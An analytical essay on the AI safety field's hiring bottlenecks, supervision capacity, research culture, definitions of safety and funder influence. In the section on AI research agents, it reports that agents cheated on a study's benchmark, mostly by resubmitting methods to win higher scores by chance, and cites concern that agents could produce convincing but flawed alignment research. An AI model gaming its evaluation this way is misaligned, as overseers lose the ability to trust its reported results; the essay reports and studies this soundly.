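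Few of the advertised jobs are clearly meant for beginners. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* covers 69 openings at eight AI safety organisations on 17 June 2026. Only 6%, about four jobs, had a title such as "junior" or "fellow" or asked for at most two years' experience, while 46% had an explicitly senior title. Most of the other titles did not indicate seniority, and some of those jobs may be open to beginners. But employers fill many posts without advertising them, which favours people they already know.

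### Why employers with money turn people away

In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman of MATS conducted 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders at AI companies, non-profits, think tanks and government bodies. MATS chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field, and few of the interviews were about governance. Teichman also analysed the answers and wrote the report, which summarises his impressions and does not give the number of people who held each view.

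The employers' main difficulty was a shortage of senior people who could supervise others. If an organisation has four senior researchers who can each supervise three juniors, it has room for 12 juniors. Once those places are filled, a donation to hire six more is of little use, because the new staff would take supervision away from the first 12. The organisation will prefer to wait for someone who can work alone. It will also become more cautious about hiring juniors, since each bad hire takes up one of the 12 places. A growing organisation can therefore become more selective even while it has money to spend.

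Employers most trusted recommendations from people they knew who had worked with the candidate. One complained that every professor calls their students brilliant. Fellowships are therefore useful to employers, because a mentor watches the fellow work for months. MATS has an interest in that conclusion, but the interviews also produced the criticism that its three-month projects are often too short to tell whether someone is independent or only works well under close supervision.

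Some larger organisations had the capacity to grow, but internal limits on staff numbers, rather than a lack of supervisors, held them back. The leading AI companies also separate safety research from the work of building its results into products. The product work usually requires years of software engineering experience, and the companies fill many of these posts with their own engineers.

*What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) gives a more encouraging account. Barnes and Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours surveyed 38 leaders of organisations working on advanced AI. The leaders found it hardest to hire chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who knew about AI. Several said that talented people, or those with one to three years of relevant experience, might need only a short course or fellowship to learn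 enough about AI safety.

That advice explicitly excluded technical research, so it does not contradict what employers told MATS. A course may be enough for a former civil servant to start useful policy work, but a programmer who takes the same course still has to learn how to choose and run experiments. Barnes was writing to encourage job seekers, which may also have affected his emphasis.

BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* falls between the two. Its interviewees wanted people who could lead work independently, but they accepted experience from outside the field if the candidate cared about AI risk. These employers had fewer than 50 staff each and could not match the salaries of large technology companies, so some of the shortage reflects the pay they offered. BlueDot's article ends by recommending its own course, and all three organisations have a stake in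 the job market they describe.

### Why more juniors do not quickly produce more supervisors

Suppose a field has 100 senior researchers. Each can train three juniors a year, and a junior needs five years to become senior. Each year, 10% of every group leaves.

| Year | Senior researchers | Juniors they can train |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 300 |
| 2 | 90 | 270 |
| 3 | 81 | 243 |
| 4 | 73 | 219 |
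| 5 | 66 | 197 |
| 6 | 236 | 709 |

The figures are the same whether 300 or 3,000 juniors want training in the first year. Extra applicants help only if employers choose better people from the larger group. Training capacity falls by a third before it recovers, because seniors leave before anyone is ready to replace them. In year 6, the 177 remaining members of the first intake become senior and capacity more than triples. A real field would change more gradually, since people don't all need exactly five years to become senior. But a field that stopped training juniors because it was short of supervisors would still be short of them in year 6.

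### Ways to get more from the supervisors

Research managers could help almost immediately by taking over the planning and coaching that don't need a senior scientist. If they let each senior scientist train four juniors instead of three, the field in the example could train 100 more people in the first year. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety*, based partly on a conversation with MATS's co-executive director Ryan Kidd, recommends the job to project managers and executive coaches as well as researchers. Such managers are hard to find because people drawn to AI safety usually want to do research themselves.

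There is little evidence that research managers increase capacity by as much as a third. Fellows and mentors at MATS guessed that research management helped them accomplish about 10% more. Someone with little research experience also cannot easily teach research taste, the skill that MATS thought hardest to develop.

Recruiting mid-career scientists would add supervisors without a five-year wait. Twenty recruits who could each train three juniors a year would provide 60 places. The recruits would first have to learn the subject, however, and Myers's work on biomedical grants suggests that getting scientists to change direction can be expensive. Employers told BlueDot in interviews that they would accept experience from elsewhere, which partly supports this remedy, but their willingness to hire such people does not show that those people go on to supervise well.

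New organisations create posts and can employ people whom existing ones overlook. But a senior researcher who leaves to start one does not add to the number of senior researchers, and may have less time to supervise while raising money. 80,000 Hours thinks there is plenty of room and funding for founders, especially those starting companies that work on interpretability and security. No one seems to have published solid evidence that the field has too few founders, or counted how many new organisations survive.

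MATS's extensions of 6 to 12 months give fellows more practice and employers more work to judge them by, but they use more supervision per person. Some of the employers MATS interviewed wanted four-week trials instead, which would let them assess four or five times as many candidates. A short trial may identify someone who can already work independently, but it gives a beginner little time to develop that ability.

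### Whether hiring practice makes the shortage worse

Employers can also create a shortage by overlooking people who could do the job. The evidence for this comes mostly from operations and management. A separate set of eight interviews found that people usually got these jobs through personal connections. Hiring managers who had spent their careers in AI safety could find it hard to interpret experience in government or consulting. Several interviewees thought a competent senior professional could learn enough about the field for most of these jobs in weeks, while the judgment these people bring takes years to acquire.

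One reader of these findings objected that weeks would be too short without a great deal of individual mentoring. Organisations also have reason to want managers who understand the field, because a manager may later have to choose research priorities. That reason is weaker for an accountant, so requiring the same familiarity with AI safety makes the accountant's job unnecessarily hard to fill.

The most obvious waste for researchers is that each employer or fellowship assesses them from scratch. Many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for, and most send rejected applicants general advice to try again. The employers MATS interviewed wanted mentors to evaluate each fellow on a standard form, covering qualities such as independence and research taste. Fellows could then take a credible reference to employers who did not know them. Mentors' general impressions might still dominate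 the ratings, as they seem to have at MATS, and a common form would spread one mentor's mistake to every employer.

Better hiring would match more people with existing posts, but it would not give senior researchers more time to supervise. It would ease the shortage of supervisors most if the field is overlooking people who can already supervise.

### What AI research agents can do

Employers told MATS that AI tools were already changing the work of juniors. Experienced engineers could spot badly designed code and tell an AI agent how to fix it, while junior engineers often accepted code that someone later had to rewrite. Many employers still wanted people who could quickly run experiments within an established line of research. Within two to five years, they expected to need fewer juniors for technical tasks and more people who could choose research directions and direct AI systems.

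*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested how much of this work AI agents can do. The study, by researchers at Anthropic and Berkeley, covered ten kinds of bad behaviour in AI models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users' false beliefs) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards). For each behaviour, five agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed ways to retrain a small model and shared their results. Each attempt had about 30 minutes of training on one GPU.

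The agents tried to improve the model's scores on three to five benchmarks per problem. Chen and colleagues measured the share of the gap to a perfect score that a method closed:

Gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A method that raised a score from 40% to 85% would close 75% of the gap to 100% (45 ÷ 60). The researchers combined the benchmarks using the geometric mean, which penalises uneven results. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks but only 10% on a third would score 43% overall, compared with an ordinary average of 63%. The researchers rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

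The best methods reduced all ten problems. They also worked on a benchmark the agents had not seen and on larger models, and generally did well in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), most often by resubmitting the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. Chen and colleagues excluded these attempts, but someone has to build and check the monitoring that finds them.

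For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas on seven of the problems. Each was paid $150 an hour for up to eight hours. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven problems, after searching for an average of 6.4 hours. At about $4 per agent-hour, five agents would cost $128 over that time, excluding GPUs and the initial literature review, while eight hours of one researcher's time cost $1,200.

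The comparison is biased towards the agents. They saw their results and tried again, which the human researchers could not do, and their figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so luck raises it. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat it as a direct comparison. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and six human researchers closed 20%, but the 20% is the average of the human ideas. The company also says the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human one, which would mean the best human idea closed about 65% of the gap if the company means percentage points, or about 71% if it means a relative improvement.

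Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results, but they still relied on human research. All the agents began by reading published work, 98% of their methods for sycophancy used one known technique, and humans had built the benchmarks. The study therefore shows that agents can search effectively for solutions once people have defined a problem and a way to measure success.

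For many alignment problems, no one can reliably test whether a solution works. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI agents could produce research on these problems that looks convincing but contains serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice. A developer might then believe a dangerous system was safe and release it. Finding such errors requires experienced researchers, who are already scarce.

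### Fewer juniors or more research per supervisor

If agents can test 150 methods in two days, an employer has less reason to hire a junior researcher to test five in a month, especially as the agents cost little and employers expect to need fewer people for such tasks. Fellowships that mainly teach people to run experiments would then prepare them for a shrinking number of posts.

Agents could instead let each supervisor's group do more. A junior researcher who directs several agents might answer questions that once needed a whole team, and employers might hire more people because each produces more. The automated-researcher study is an example of what a fellow can do with agents and company mentors, since its first author, Chen Yueh-Han, belongs to Anthropic's fellowship programme.

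The choice also affects how many supervisors the field will have later. Suppose the senior researchers in the earlier example spend a third of their supervision time checking agents, so each trains two juniors a year instead of three. They may produce more research immediately, but in year 6 the field would have 177 senior researchers instead of 236. Employers who save money by replacing juniors with agents would not bear most of that loss, because many of the juniors would have gone on to supervise elsewhere.

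## Who decides what counts as AI safety research

The people who run training programmes and grant calls influence both how many researchers the field has and what they study. In 2025 a Canadian who wanted to study deepfakes could apply to CIFAR, but the UK's Alignment Project would probably have rejected the same proposal because its topic was not misaligned AI. MATS's advisers preferred mentors who worked on oversight and control to those who worked on interpretability, which affected what the next cohort of fellows could study. Applicants with similar research experience or references from AI safety organisations also seem to have had an advantage.

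Small preferences add up when applicants must pass several stages. Suppose 20 of 100 applicants work on an unusual subject, and at each of three stages they are 30% less likely to get through than everyone else. Their share falls from 20% of applicants to about 8% of those selected, although nobody set out to exclude the subject.

Beliefs can matter too. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* says dedication to the cause is "critical" for people who want to recruit and train others, because committed people find it easier to inspire newcomers. This is sensible advice for recruiters, but it means that students with doubts will mostly meet people who don't share them.

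### A study of the field's culture

Ahmed, Jaźwińska, Ahlawat and colleagues (2024), in *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, examined how people in AI safety maintain a shared set of beliefs and methods. They began in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was giving large sums to the field through his FTX Future Fund. Shazeda Ahmed had often met members of this close-knit community as a graduate student at Berkeley. She told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that she wanted to see how the money would affect their influence.

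The study covers web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. According to CITP, Princeton's centre for technology policy, the team also examined how alignment specialists work.

Ahmed described some of the findings in a podcast interview, Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*. Many newcomers had studied computing, engineering, mathematics, physics or philosophy, and they read the same few books, including Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Toby Ord's *The Precipice*. Researchers posted work on forums without peer review, and others quickly built on it. Career advisers directed people to problems they considered important, solvable and neglected. Members then took jobs in AI companies, universities and policy organisations, so a fairly small community could reach people with far more power.

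Prizes let a funder choose the question that many people will work on. In September 2022 the Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would change its views on AI. The fund invited people to disagree with it, but the prize also gave them a reason to work on forecasts instead of technical solutions. FTX went bankrupt that November, and the fund collapsed with it.

Ahmed thinks the community is less interdisciplinary than its reputation suggests and takes only selected ideas from fields such as philosophy and geopolitics. Such a community risks mistaking repeated opinions for independent confirmation. Suppose nine researchers each have a 70% chance of judging a question correctly. If they judge independently, the majority will be right about 90% of the time. If eight of them copy the ninth, all nine will agree but be right only 70% of the time.

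The study describes how ideas spread, but it cannot measure how much of the field's research or government policy they changed. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* goes further, using the study to describe a culture that drives much of today's research and policymaking. The study also started from one funder's grants, so it probably describes the people around effective altruism better than it describes university researchers who work on robustness. By 2026, most safety papers at the main machine-learning conferences had no visible link to the organisations and funders in the network.

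The study appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday* on AI and power. The issue's editors told Hendrix that such papers had struggled to find a publisher, and that contributors had reviewed one another's work. Sympathetic colleagues therefore reviewed the study, which itself examines how another community produces knowledge outside ordinary peer review. Its observations may still be right, but they would be more convincing if researchers with no stake in the dispute confirmed them.

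Defenders of the field can reply that forums let researchers share and criticise results within days, which is useful when AI changes quickly. Ahmed herself found most of her interviewees earnest, and not all of them believed in effective altruism. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that by building their own institutions, researchers escaped some of academia's burdens but may have lost some of academia's strengths. Open Philanthropy is Transformer's main funder, so it has helped to pay for criticism of the field.

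### A proposed code for safety research

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes explicit rules for evidence. Most AI researchers report average performance, which can conceal rare disasters. A system that handles 99.9% of requests correctly still makes 10,000 mistakes in 10 million requests, and a safety researcher needs to know how bad the worst of them could be. The paper's eight principles include independent verification and a structured account of what remains uncertain. Journals, funders and laboratories would score research on a three-level scale. Four levels of disclosure would let researchers withhold dangerous details or trade secrets without hiding everything from reviewers.

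Navaie checked ten alignment papers for signs of good practice. Nine discussed their limitations properly and four reported worst-case or adversarial results, but none cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its main claim. Because the sample is so small, this result is compatible with up to about 28% of alignment papers citing such a check. Navaie scored the papers alone, and a larger study with a second scorer is under way.

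Other researchers can rarely replicate a result before it is published, which makes the absence of independent checks less surprising. A fairer test would look for replications two or three years later and compare alignment with other areas of machine learning. The code would do little about uniform thinking, since researchers could check every result carefully while all studying the same few subjects. If only one team adopted the code, it would bear extra burdens that its competitors avoided, as Navaie acknowledges.

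### Research on racial harm

In November 2026, Silva and her co-author Serena Oduro published *Whose Safety?*, the classification of papers from ten conferences described earlier. They wanted to know whether research on racial harm had grown along with AI safety research. A language model classified 69,290 titles and abstracts, then reread the papers it had labelled as safety or ethics and recorded their methods, the harms they mentioned and any communities they named. Silva and Oduro defined safety narrowly, as research on misalignment, misuse and loss of control in highly capable systems, because AI companies use a similar definition in their safety policies.

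The last column and some of the shares below follow from their counts.

| | 2020 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accepted papers | 6,946 | 20,160 | 2.9-fold |
| AI safety | 34 (0.5%) | 1,282 (6.4%) | 38-fold |
| AI ethics | 318 (4.6%) | 1,213 (6.0%) | 3.8-fold |
| Ethics papers focused on race | 17 (0.24%) | 69 (0.34%) | 4.1-fold |

Research on racial harm grew far more slowly than safety research, but slightly faster than ethics research and noticeably faster than the conferences themselves. These totals don't suggest that safety research displaced it, but the two stayed largely at different conferences. Three ethics conferences published 55% of all papers focused on race but only 2.5% of the papers in the study. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities.

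Silva and Oduro explain this with the work of Sylvia Wynter, who argued that Western thought treats the white bourgeois man as if he represented all humanity. On their account, AI safety researchers see a harm as a catastrophe if it would reach that man, and as mere bias if it falls on Black people. They derived three predictions from the theory and said what results would contradict them. All three held: research on racial harm stayed out of the conferences where safety researchers publish, safety researchers relied on tests of models instead of evidence from people, and papers described racial harm as bias, not as a safety problem.

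The same results would appear if safety and ethics were two specialisms with different methods. About 94% of safety papers used automated measurements and only about 1% studied people, compared with roughly 69% and 10% of ethics papers. Researchers who study only models will rarely name any group of people. Silva and Oduro recorded which communities were named only for papers focused on race, so their data can't show whether women or disabled people are equally absent. If they are, the absence of Black communities probably reflects a focus on models more than a judgment about whose harm matters.

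Their definition also produced part of the result. They told the language model to put social bias under ethics unless a paper treated it mainly as a problem of advanced AI. They acknowledge this and offer three measures that they consider independent of the labels. But one of these is the number of safety papers that mention race, which counts only papers the model had already labelled as safety. Another is the number of papers on race that described the harm in safety terms, which was only 3 of 254. That measure doesn't depend on the labels, but researchers usually use the words "bias" and "fairness" for discrimination, however severe they think it is.

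Their explanation also fits poorly with how few of the safety papers concerned catastrophe. Only 28 dealt mainly with control, deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risks. The data therefore support the claim that research on racial harm stands largely outside AI safety, but they do not show why.

The separation can still do damage. Several of the papers found that alignment training and toxic-language filters, both meant to make models safer, harmed users from racial minorities, especially speakers of African American English. The papers presented this as ethics research, so a safety team that read only safety papers could miss this side effect of its own methods.

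### Narrow and broad definitions

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend a very broad definition of AI safety research as any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. Fairness and privacy research would qualify along with research on loss of control, and funders would judge each project on its merits.

People who prefer a narrow definition usually argue that the most severe risks should come first. Geoffrey Hinton has called the prospect of machines surpassing people "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination". A 1% chance of killing 8 billion people means 80 million expected deaths, so even an unlikely catastrophe could justify a lot of funding. Critics reply that the 1% is a guess, while discrimination is happening now and researchers can measure whether a remedy works. They also object that the people who define catastrophe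 are seldom the people harmed by current systems.

A narrow definition makes it easier for funders to reject research that has been relabelled as safety. Under a broad one, an agency could truthfully report spending £10 million on safety even if none of it funded research on misaligned AI. The agency could avoid this confusion by publishing what it spends on each subject, though researchers would still disagree about how the money should be divided.

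Much of the difficulty comes from the word "safety". Roytburg and Miller's study of safety and ethics authors defined it more broadly than Silva and Oduro did. For papers that both studies covered, Silva and Oduro's model matched 81% of Roytburg and Miller's ethics labels but only 27% of their safety labels. It classified most of the other safety papers as reliability or general machine learning.

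Roytburg and Miller also found that more than 80% of collaborations took place within either the safety or the ethics community. If authors chose partners at random, the expected share would be

Within-group share = p² + (1 − p)²

where p is the proportion of authors in one of the groups. This gives 50% for groups of equal size and 52% for a 60–40 split, so the separation is much greater than chance. But any two specialisms would show some separation, and a comparison with two other neighbouring fields would reveal whether this one is unusual. Contact between the communities also looks fragile, because about 5% of papers accounted for over 85% of the links between them. If a few well-connected authors changed subject, much of the contact could disappear.

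### The influence of funders and AI companies

Asya's team at Coefficient Giving has 11 staff and gave away more than $150 million in 2025, or almost $14 million per staff member. When so few people allocate so much money, their judgment has great influence, even if every grant is reasonable.

Some of philanthropists' influence is well documented. Open Philanthropy chose the subjects of its own 2025 call. It also helped pay for the US National Science Foundation's safety programme, which affected what a public agency could offer. The Future Fund paid for some computer science professors to take time off teaching. Ahmed told Hendrix that the professors saw this as an ordinary grant and did not look into the ideas behind it.

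It is much harder to show that funders change researchers' conclusions. Applicants may avoid criticising a funder or choose questions they expect it to like, but they have little reason to admit this. Open Philanthropy's name appears in about 5% of safety papers at the main conferences, so it has probably influenced the training of newcomers more than it has influenced published research.

Coefficient Giving also has a conflict of interest, because Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune has provided most of its money, invested in Anthropic. Its grant-makers therefore have a reason to be careful with any grant that could help or embarrass Anthropic, although this does not mean that the investment has changed a decision.

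AI companies have more direct control over research on their own products. They decide which outsiders can study a model's inner workings, their staff propose projects to fellows, and several of them help pay for the Alignment Project. Silva and Oduro argue that companies' safety policies also influence which tests researchers develop, though they didn't trace any research project back to a policy. Most of these policies set thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control but none for racial discrimination, though Nvidia and Cohere do cover discrimination.

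Medicine has much better evidence on company funding. In a 2017 review of research on drugs and medical devices, Andreas Lundh and colleagues found that company-sponsored studies were 27% more likely than others to report that a treatment worked. No comparable estimate seems to exist for AI safety. Companies in the field also publish unflattering results. The study of automated researchers, for example, reported its agents' cheating, although Anthropic's summary of the results on deception presented the agents too favourably.

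### Independent review and pooled funds

Independent reviewers can stop a funder from favouring its friends or blocking inconvenient research. They do less to prevent uniform thinking if they all come from the same community. A funder could include reviewers from ethics, safety engineering and social science, publish its reasons for rejecting shortlisted proposals, and fund some research by its critics.

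The Alignment Project could also reserve money for checking results. Five per cent of its £27 million would be £1.35 million, enough for 13 replications at £100,000 each. The replication teams would need access to the same models, so a company that paid for the original research would have to agree to this in advance.

Pooled funds make it harder for a donor to direct money to its favourite project, but they can also make unusual ideas less likely to be funded. Suppose five funders each have a 30% chance of liking a proposal, and they judge independently. The chance that at least one will fund it is 83% (1 − 0.7⁵). If they pool their money and require a majority, the chance falls to 16%. A pool could keep some variety by letting each member choose a few projects alone.

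### Whether safety training helps capability research

Safety programmes can also supply people and methods to those trying to make AI more powerful. An estimated 4.5% of fellows work at leading AI companies outside safety teams. If about 80% work in AI safety, there are roughly 18 fellows in safety for each one in such a job. The programmes would still do net harm if one capability researcher did more harm than 18 safety researchers did good, which is unlikely for an ordinary engineer but possible for the founder of a successful company.

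In 2025 three people from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. In *casebash's Shortform*, the forum writer casebash argued that people damage trust and make similar organisations harder to fund when they use knowledge from such an institute to speed up AI. He wanted organisations to be more careful about whom they hired.

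Methods may matter more than people, because any company can copy a method. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed that a system could learn complicated behaviour from people's choices between pairs of examples. Christiano saw this partly as a way to make AI follow human intentions. OpenAI later used the technique to train ChatGPT, which made its model less likely to produce harmful answers and much easier to sell.

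Richard Ren and colleagues (2024) found that scores on many safety tests rise with a model's general ability. A researcher who improves such a score may only have made the model more capable. Funders could reduce this problem by asking applicants to show that a method improves safety more than a general increase in ability would.

AI companies can reply that they need safety staff whatever outsiders think of their products. If trained people refused to work for them, the companies would probably hire others who knew or cared less about the risks. This is a good argument if the companies would release the same systems at the same time anyway. It is weaker if safety work removes an obstacle to release, as it may have done with ChatGPT, because the same researcher then makes each system safer and brings forward the next, more powerful one.

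The more careful hiring that casebash suggests might keep some people from moving to capability work. But testing applicants' beliefs would also exclude some of the people most likely to notice the field's mistakes. Organisations could instead ask staff to accept limits on how they use confidential information, which would apply equally to believers and sceptics.
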